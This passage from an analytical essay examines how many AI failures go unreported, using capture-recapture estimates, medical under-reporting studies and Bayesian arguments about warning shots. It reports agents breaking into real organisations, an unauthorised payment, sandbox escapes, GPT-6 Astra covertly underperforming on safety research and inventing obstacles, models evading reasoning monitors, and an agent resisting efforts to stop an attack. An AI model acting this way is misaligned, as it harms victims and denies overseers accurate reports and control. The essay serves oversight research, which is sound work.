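The estimate can also be too high. Employees may not report a failure if they know the monitor has already flagged it. If that cuts the overlap from 12 to 6 and neither list changes length, the estimate doubles to 200. Poor record-keeping also raises the estimate, since a company may not realise that an engineer's complaint and an automated alert describe the same event.

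Failures that neither channel could ever catch don't affect the estimate. If the original 100 failures were joined by 500 false but plausible research summaries that the monitor can't recognise and no employee checks, the lists would still contain 40 and 30 cases with 12 in common. The estimate would still be 100, although there would now be 600 failures.

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and found no real case in the most severe category, which includes coherent scheming. OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as others.

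This is good evidence that the monitor catches the kinds of failure that employees notice. But the capture-recapture formula would give an implausibly low estimate here. If every employee report is also on the monitor's list, then $m$ equals $b$, and the estimated total is the number the monitor found, with nothing unseen. Employees probably reported mostly obvious cases, which a monitor should find most easily.

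Even for those cases, a perfect record leaves some doubt. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had caught them all, it could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones, by the rule of three. Finding no severe cases among tens of millions of sessions would imply an extremely low rate if the monitor could recognise scheming reliably, but a scheming model would have a reason to hide its scheming. Monitors also have to be running, and OpenAI's were not during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

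Comparing channels that miss failures for different reasons would be more informative. For example, a monitor might read an agent's transcripts while an engineer, who hasn't seen them, checks the customer's server for unexpected changes. The engineer could find damage that the agent had described as a success.

### Putting limits on what is missing

Often a company has read only the runs that looked suspicious and has no second channel, but it can still calculate the highest and lowest failure rates consistent with its data. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for incomplete data. Srivastava and Sah (2026) recommend applying it to AI incident databases in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*.

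If staff read the 200 most suspicious of 1,000 agent runs and find failures in 20, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 82%, because none or all of the other 800 runs may have failed. The range is 80 percentage points wide because 80% of the runs went unread.

Staff can narrow this range by assuming that the runs they didn't read fail no more often than the ones they did, which failed 10% of the time. The range then shrinks to between 2% and 10%. The assumption is reasonable if staff are good at spotting suspicious runs, but it is least safe for skilled deception, because an agent that hides its failures well may produce runs that don't look suspicious.

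Public databases pose a harder problem, because outsiders usually don't know how many failures are missing. If a share $\rho$ of failures goes unreported and $R$ are on record, the actual number is $R/(1-\rho)$. This unreported share is one minus visibility. Small differences in it matter a great deal when it is high:

| Assumed unreported share | Actual failures if 20 are on record |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 |
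| 90% | 200 |
| 99% | 2,000 |

Someone who knows only that the unreported share is between 50% and 99% is left with a fiftyfold range.

Unreported failures also make comparisons between products less certain. Suppose the public record contains 10 failures per 100,000 conversations for one chatbot and 20 for another. If both have the same unreported share, the second fails twice as often. But if each chatbot's unreported share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the second might fail ten times as often as the first or less than half as often, so the record alone can't establish which is more reliable.

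Srivastava and Sah ask whether systems with more automation do more harm when they fail, and warn that the range of possible answers widens as the share of unreported failures grows. Automation probably affects that share. A bank employee who approves each AI lending decision can notice and report mistakes, whereas a fully automatic system may make the same mistakes unseen. The bank with the employee could therefore have the safer system and still record more failures.

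A range can become too wide to be useful. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate if the plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100, or if experts can't agree on a range. They tried to find trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams but did not reach a classification for either. Attackers don't announce what they are doing, and their failed attempts go unreported.

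The researchers could say more about chatbots and self-harm, but they still allowed for an error of roughly a factor of two. They estimated 4 million bad responses in 2025, with a range of 2 to 8 million. The six individual cases in the AI Incident Database set a minimum, but it is too far below the estimate to narrow the range much. The factor of two is also the researchers' rough judgment, so the true figure could be outside the range.

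### What medicine found when it checked

Medicine's reporting systems are much older than those for AI, and researchers have measured how much the medical systems miss. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. For each study, it compared the harmful side effects found by an intensive search with those reported to a local, regional or national system.

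In the median study, 94% of the side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At 82%, there are between five and six actual cases for every report, and at 98% there are 50. The true figures may be higher, since even an intensive search can miss side effects.

Serious side effects often went unreported too. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, however, the median for the more serious ones was 95%. Another 19 studies looked at specific serious reactions to specific drugs, which might be expected to attract attention, and the median was 85%.

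Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared ways of finding physical injuries to which medical care had contributed. They took a random sample of 795 adult patients at three large American hospitals in October 2004 and applied three methods to the same patients:

- Trained reviewers searched each patient's chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or a prescription for an antidote. A trigger prompted them to investigate whether the patient had come to harm, and a physician checked their findings. This method found 354 injuries.
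- A computer searched the diagnostic codes that hospitals record when patients leave. It found 35.
- The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained four.

Voluntary reports captured about 1% of the 393 known injuries. At one of the hospitals, chart reviewers found 161 injuries, and the reporting system contained none of them. These hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so indifference probably doesn't explain the missing reports.

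Chart review also missed injuries. Of the eight in the most severe category, death, the chart reviewers found four and the computer search found the other four. The totals for the three methods add up to exactly 393, so the published figures show no overlap between them. Perhaps the researchers credited each injury to just one method. Either way, capture-recapture doesn't work on these figures, because its formula divides by the overlap, which is zero.

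The study has a potential conflict of interest. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the trigger method and partly funded the research, and all the researchers had some affiliation with the institute. But other work also suggests that voluntary reports miss most injuries. Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy*, puts the share of injuries they catch at 2% to 8%. He explains that reporting takes time, that doctors do it far less than nurses, and that staff often fear punishment.

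The definition of harm also affects the result. Classen and colleagues found 49 injuries per 100 admissions, whereas two influential earlier studies that Sharek cites found 3.7 and 2.9. The newer study counted unpreventable injuries and many that caused no major disability. American patients had also become sicker on average, so the rates alone do not show that hospitals had become more than ten times as dangerous.

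### What carries over to AI

The medical evidence gives good reason to doubt that voluntary reports will capture most AI failures, even serious ones, but it doesn't provide a multiplier for AI incident counts. The 94% figure is about doctors and drug side effects, and even there the results varied widely. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so a reporting rate measured for one model might not hold for the next. And unlike a drug, an AI model can give a false account of its own failures.

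Hospitals also know how many patients they admitted, so Classen's team could draw a random sample and report that about a third of admissions involved an injury. A public AI database has no list of the conversations and agent runs in which nothing went wrong. AI companies hold such lists for their own services, and Srivastava and Sah think the most direct way to get them is to partner with the organisations that deploy AI. Even with these lists, researchers have to decide whether to count conversations, runs or single actions, because one run can last for hours and contain several failures.

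Another advantage of hospital charts is that staff create one for every patient before anyone knows whether something will go wrong. A chart also combines the work of several people, so if a doctor gives too much of a drug and doesn't mention it, the laboratory result or the antidote prescription may still reveal the overdose. With an AI agent, the easiest record to read is often the agent's own description of its work. If the agent skips half its tests and reports that they all passed, someone who reads only that description won't find out.

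Reviewers therefore need records that the agent can't write or edit, such as network traffic, permission changes and the state of a server before and after a job. AISI got its first clue from such a record, when data leaving the network triggered an alert.

The trigger method could transfer well to agent runs. A reviewer might look for deleted logs, disabled backups or a test file that an agent changed just before the tests passed, then investigate those runs more closely. Reviewing a run would take longer than reviewing a hospital chart, which Sharek puts at about 20 minutes. Claude's break-in runs, for example, each contained 10 to 34 hours of activity. Reviewers would also need to read some runs without triggers to learn what their triggers miss.

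To measure the share of failures that go unreported, a company could draw a random sample of runs, ask reviewers from outside the team to check each one against independent records, and see which failures were already on its incident list. If the reviewers found 50 failures and the list contained three of them, the unreported share would be 94% for that product and period, or higher if the reviewers had missed other unlisted failures. California's count of OpenAI's losses of control can't replace such a study, because it contains only cases that staff had already found.

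## How hidden failures distort judgments about warning shots

Most people who argue about AI risk have no estimate of how many failures go unseen, so they reason from the ones they have heard about. Some conclude that AI can't be very dangerous yet, because nothing very bad has happened. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems that could cause a catastrophe would first cause smaller failures, and some of these would be warning shots.
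2. If such failures had happened, the public would have heard about them.
3. The public has heard of none.

Inferring from a lack of warning shots that the danger is low or distant is an argument from silence. Such arguments can be sound when the event would have been noticed if it had happened. Someone who lives beside a railway and hears nothing all night can conclude that no train passed, but can't rule out a bicycle, which might have been too quiet to hear.

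### Would dangerous systems give a warning?

The events of 2026 partly support the first premise. Agents broke into companies and left notes for one another without causing a catastrophe, and often did so clumsily. These models evidently did not hold back until they could succeed at something bigger. But the premise is about systems that could cause a catastrophe, and Kokotajlo worried in 2020 that a system clever enough to do that would also be clever enough to wait. Some catastrophes may also have no smaller version. A terrorist group that uses an AI model to design a pathogen might succeed at its first serious attempt.

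The third premise was much easier to defend in June 2026 than in November. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world. California's attorney general dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. Both views could be right, since a foreseeable accident can still reveal something about the AI involved.

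The attack arguably counts as a warning shot in the social sense. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that it and the incidents that followed led top AI executives to call for slower development. Whether it counts in the evidential sense is less clear, because people disagree about how much a hacking test that went wrong reveals about the risk of catastrophe.

A sceptic can accept all this but argue that a warning shot requires an agent to set up a copy of itself beyond its developer's control and keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. As far as the public knows, no agent has done this. The third premise is true again under this stricter standard, but the sceptic still has to show that outsiders would have heard about such a case.

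Even if all three premises were true, they would be stronger evidence about existing systems than about future ones, which may have new capabilities.

### Eddington's fishing net

The second premise depends on how people find out about failures. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, the astronomer Arthur Eddington (1939) described a scientist with a similar problem (passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*). A fish expert casts a net into the sea and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. Both conclusions are true of everything he has caught.

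The expert reached the first conclusion only because smaller creatures slip through the net's mesh. Casting the same net another hundred times would make him more confident in a wrong conclusion, so he would learn more by measuring the holes.

Eddington's net stood for the senses and intellectual tools of physicists. For AI failures, the net is the series of filters between a failure and the public record. An agent that breaks into other people's servers is a large fish, because the victim may notice. An agent that skips half its tests and reports that they all passed usually slips through. Someone who knew only the published cases might conclude that agents break into servers more often than they skip tests, even though nobody has compared how often each happens.

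The philosopher Elliott Sober uses the fishing example in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) to illustrate an observation selection effect, in which the method of observing limits what anyone can observe. He compares hypotheses by their likelihoods, meaning how probable each one makes an observation. The observation favours the hypothesis with the higher likelihood, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strongly.

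Sober's central example is the search for fossils of intermediate forms between two species. If finding one would favour the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, then failing to find one must favour the hypothesis that they don't, because the probabilities of finding and not finding a fossil add up to one. But one result can be much stronger evidence than the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of having found such a fossil by now is 1% if the species share an ancestor. If they don't, the chance is 0.01%, because someone might misidentify a fossil. Finding one would then favour a shared ancestor by 100 to 1, while finding none would favour separate origins by only 1.01 to 1.

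Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in an essay on Read the Sequences that a missing observation can be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce that observation. The lack of AI warning shots is therefore some evidence of safety, but anyone who cites it has to say how likely the public would have been to hear of a warning shot. Mengesha and colleagues say one of the basic problems with raw incident counts is that analysts don't ask this and treat missing data as if no harm had occurred.

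### How much a silent year is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much judgments about warning shots depend on whether failures become public. Serious precursor failures are those that would be strong evidence of catastrophic risk. AI systems cause an average of ten a year in a dangerous world and one a year in a safer world. Each failure becomes public with probability $v$.

If failures happen independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the expected number of public ones is $\lambda v$. Divide the year into $n$ short intervals. The chance that no failure becomes public in a given interval is about $1 - \lambda v/n$, so the chance of a completely silent year is

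$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda v}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-\lambda v}$

as the intervals get shorter. That gives $e^{-10v}$ for the dangerous world and $e^{-v}$ for the safer one.

| Visibility | Chance of silence in the dangerous world | Chance of silence in the safer world | What silence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in both | 0.7% | 61% | The safer world, by about 90 to 1 |
| 0.02 in both | 82% | 98% | The safer world, by about 1.2 to 1 |
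| 0.02 in the dangerous world, 0.5 in the safer one | 82% | 61% | The dangerous world, by about 1.35 to 1 |

Someone who initially thinks the two worlds equally likely would put the chance of the dangerous one at about 1% after a year with no public incidents if visibility is high (0.5), but at about 45% if it is low (0.02). At the lower visibility, it would take 25 such years to provide as much evidence as one year at the higher visibility.

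An absence of public failures can even be evidence of danger if dangerous systems are better at escaping notice. If the dangerous world has 10 failures a year with a visibility of 0.02, and the safer world has 1 with a visibility of 0.5, the dangerous world produces only 0.2 public failures a year, compared with 0.5 in the safer world. In general, silence is evidence for whichever world has the lower $\lambda v$, the failure rate multiplied by visibility.

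Failures might become less visible as models become more capable. According to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra helped with safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, with instructions that described the work as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description.

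OpenAI's monitors did not flag any misalignment in most of the sessions that had first worried the researchers. Marcus Williams, commenting on the results, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that the model might treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid openly refusing them. Whatever its cause, the underperformance could slow safety research without producing an event that anyone would report. Zvi notes that OpenAI has also found that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

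Greater danger can also make failures more visible. The more failures there are, the more likely it is that one will be spectacular enough to make companies search their logs, as the Hugging Face attack did, and that search may uncover many others. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

The formula also assumes that each failure becomes public independently of the others. Suppose every failure happens at one company, which is equally likely to publish everything or nothing. Each failure still has a visibility of 0.5, but the chance of a silent year in the dangerous world rises from 0.7% to 50%, because the company publishes nothing half the time however many failures it has. In the safer world the chance is about 68%, so a silent year is less than 1.4 times as likely there as in the dangerous world. Since a handful of companies build the most capable models, this example may be more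 realistic than the one with independent failures.

### The public record on 30 June 2026

Suppose that on 30 June 2026, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face, somebody had read everything then public about AI agents to find out whether one had ever broken into a real organisation's systems without anyone choosing that target.

In mid-June, METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. METR left out tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 cases, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it did something that could have fooled a user even on closer review. A reader could fairly conclude that agents sometimes overstepped and covered it up, including in ordinary work.

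OpenAI had also seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways before the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI pointed to its research and safety pages describing these signs. Any of those pages that were public before the attack would have been a useful clue, but none of the break-ins that AI companies have since admitted to was public then.

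On 24 September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal for Australia's Medicare scheme, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) dates the incident to 18 June. At least five similar incidents had already happened by then. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for one in January, Claude models for at least one more in April, and Gemini for three in May.

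The reader would have missed less serious events too. Agents made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce, which published the case in September, could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI. On 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. OpenAI discovered this in September. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini.

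One outsider saw part of the evidence. SiliconANGLE reports that agents first managed to write to the German wiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting it, after which backup pages appeared. But a reader of the public record had no way to learn that the traffic came from AI agents at OpenAI.

If each of the six break-ins had an independent 50% chance of becoming public by 30 June, the chance that all six would still be secret was only 1 in 64. A visibility as high as 0.5 therefore looks doubtful for such recent events, but this calculation doesn't give a reliable estimate. The break-ins were not independent, because the same supplier had run the tests behind several of them. The six also include only cases that later became public, and the other five had less time to do so by 30 June than the January case.

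The reader could have recognised on 30 June that the lack of reports was weak evidence. METR warned on the same page that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had not caught. Its catalogue also depended heavily on what Anthropic had chosen to publish, since 21 of the 44 cases came from Anthropic's system cards. Companies had shared only two cases anonymously.

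METR also noted that no agent in the catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of these cases if companies applied it. The conclusion is fair for those 44 cases, but the pattern could also result from how the cases were collected, since an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would have been unlikely to make the list.

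Three weeks later, OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The attack may have been unprecedented in scale or sophistication, but it was not the first time an AI agent had broken into a real organisation during a test. OpenAI may have had no way of knowing that.

### When the visible record overstates the danger

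The filters can also exaggerate a risk, because dramatic failures get through more easily. Similarly, climate researchers who study whether global warming made a particular flood or heatwave more likely often choose one that happened and attracted attention. Each study may be right, but nobody can study a cold spell that warming prevented, so a tally of these studies could exaggerate the share of extreme weather that warming makes worse.

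Agents that behave well are easy to overlook for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 agents reach a login page they are not authorized to get past. 990 give up and ten break in, and eight of the ten break-ins make the news. A newspaper reader knows of eight agents that reached a login page, all of which broke in, while the real break-in rate is 1%.

News coverage can also make a single case sound worse than it was. A headline about an AI agent breaking into Medicare suggests that patient records were stolen, but the portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The Associated Press also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The tip went to spam, and the police never received it.

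The tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating in September are also hard to interpret without knowing the total number of runs. Mills notes that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The real number would probably be lower, because the model could not complete its task in those tests without escaping, and most tasks don't require that.

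Disclosures can also cluster long after the failures. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote at the end of September that what had been one-off stories a few months earlier now felt like a flood. Announcements had increased, but if the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page are representative, its agents misbehaved most in May and June, when the public heard almost nothing about such failures.

The number of failures may even have been falling by the time announcements surged. OpenAI adopted its reporting framework in mid-September, which made announcements more likely. By mid-October it had stopped models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, which should have made some failures less likely. But the incidents from late summer and autumn may look few only because OpenAI had not yet found them all.

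Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi quotes, compared the disclosures to seeing two ants in a kitchen, where the best estimate of the total is more than two. That inference is sound after a quick look, but it is much weaker if someone has already searched the kitchen thoroughly.

Anthropic has come closer to uncovering its hidden failures, at least for break-ins over the internet. Its search of about 481 million transcripts found no cases as serious as the four it already knew about. OpenAI was still working through a backlog in late September, and Zvi thought it gave the public few details partly because it had too many incidents to sort through. Calvin's inference therefore applied more strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

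### Objections to the hidden-failure view

On the hidden-failure view, so many serious failures may be missing from the public record that a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. There are four main objections to this view.

#### An unseen event cannot be a warning shot

A failure that nobody hears about can't be a warning shot in the social sense, since it warns nobody, but it can still be one in the evidential sense, which doesn't depend on who knows about it.

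People can also see an event without taking it as a warning. In early July, OpenAI treated the takeover of its package service as a security fault, then resumed its tests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had evidence of the escape, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not treat it as a warning.

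The objection is also a problem for anyone who would support stricter AI rules only after a warning shot. If an event must be public to count as a warning shot, they need a reason to believe that it would become public in time.

#### Serious precursors could not stay hidden

The objection is right about some kinds of failure. Nobody could conceal an agent that shut down a national power grid for a week. The attack on Hugging Face also fits it. Sam Altman called the attack the most severe incident OpenAI had seen, and it became public within days, while many lesser cases took months.

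But "serious" can refer to the damage an event does or to what it reveals about a model. An agent can reveal a dangerous tendency without damaging anything, and such an event is easier to hide than one that does great damage. The next table applies the earlier calculation to different kinds of failure, assuming that each happens ten times a year in the dangerous world and once a year in the safer one. The visibility figures are again invented.

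| Failure | Visibility | How strongly a silent year favours the safer world |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shuts down a national power grid | 0.99 | About 7,400 to 1 |
| An agent breaks into a company with good security monitoring | 0.5 | About 90 to 1 |
| An agent breaks into a small organisation that keeps few records | 0.1 | About 2.5 to 1 |
| An agent deliberately does poor safety research inside the company that built it | 0.02 | About 1.2 to 1 |

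The lack of public reports is excellent evidence that AI has not already caused a huge and obvious disaster, but it does little to rule out that a model has shown a tendency that could lead to one.

OpenAI can also take months to find a case that it considers serious. In October it disclosed four incidents from June. It rated two of them "critical", and it had not known about three of the four until August or September. In one of the critical cases, Forlini reports, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The agent had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. The automated grader that assessed its work did not consistently flag the behaviour.

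#### Hidden failures are mostly trivial

Mills reports that most of the episodes OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating were not known to have caused real-world harm. Some were unsuccessful attempts, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. A large number of such episodes is not by itself a reason for alarm.

A small share of a large total can still matter. If 30,000 episodes were under review and one in 1,000 was serious, 30 would be serious. Both figures are invented, and the true rate of serious episodes could easily be higher or lower. The only way to find out is to examine the episodes.

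Failures that do no harm can also differ greatly in what they reveal. The false tip in Philadelphia did no harm and is weak evidence of catastrophic risk, since the model was only filling in a form it had been told to find a use for. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 also did no known harm, because the software project's maintainer rejected its malicious code. But Anthropic later found it very difficult to get the model to abandon the attack once it had begun, even by telling it that real developers were involved. That makes the second case much more relevant to whether people could stop a more capable agent.

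#### Appeals to hidden failures cannot be refuted

This objection is valid against anyone who treats every clean result as proof that AI has got better at hiding. If finding failures and finding none both support the same belief, neither is evidence for it. A sceptic can make the same mistake in reverse by dismissing each new case as a faulty test or a publicity stunt.

The hidden-failure view can avoid this if its supporters specify what kind of failure they expect, where it should be and how likely a search would be to find it. Studies of the distant past raise a similar problem, because scientists often have little chance of finding the evidence they seek. Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that missing evidence is useful there because it prompts scientists to investigate the auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect a theory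 with the evidence they expect. The argument from silence about AI assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure and told the public, and this is the assumption to investigate.

A good search can make the absence of known failures informative. Suppose that independent reviewers examine a year of records in each imaginary world and would recognise 80% of the serious failures. The chance that they find nothing is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%, in the dangerous world and $e^{-0.8}$, or about 45%, in the safer one. Finding nothing would therefore favour the safer world by about 1,300 to 1, regardless of what the companies published. The reviewers could check the 80% figure by measuring how many planted failures they recognise.

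OpenAI's pilot programme with outside evaluators may now allow some searches of this kind. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI can still withhold some material, so a finding of no problems would be stronger evidence if the evaluators explained what they could not see.

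Several results would count against the hidden-failure view:

- Independent reviewers catch most of the failures that colleagues have planted but find few serious ones that the company had missed or kept secret.
- Researchers continue to search the records from early 2026 with new methods, and no more serious cases turn up.
- Records that agents can't edit, such as network traffic, rarely contradict the agents' own reports of their work.

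For break-ins over the internet, Anthropic's search of its transcripts is some evidence against the view that many failures stay hidden, though the company did the search itself. GPT-6 Astra's worse work on safety research is evidence for the view, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If outside evaluators run tests that could reveal more cases like this and find none, anyone who still believes that OpenAI has many should have to explain how the tests missed them.
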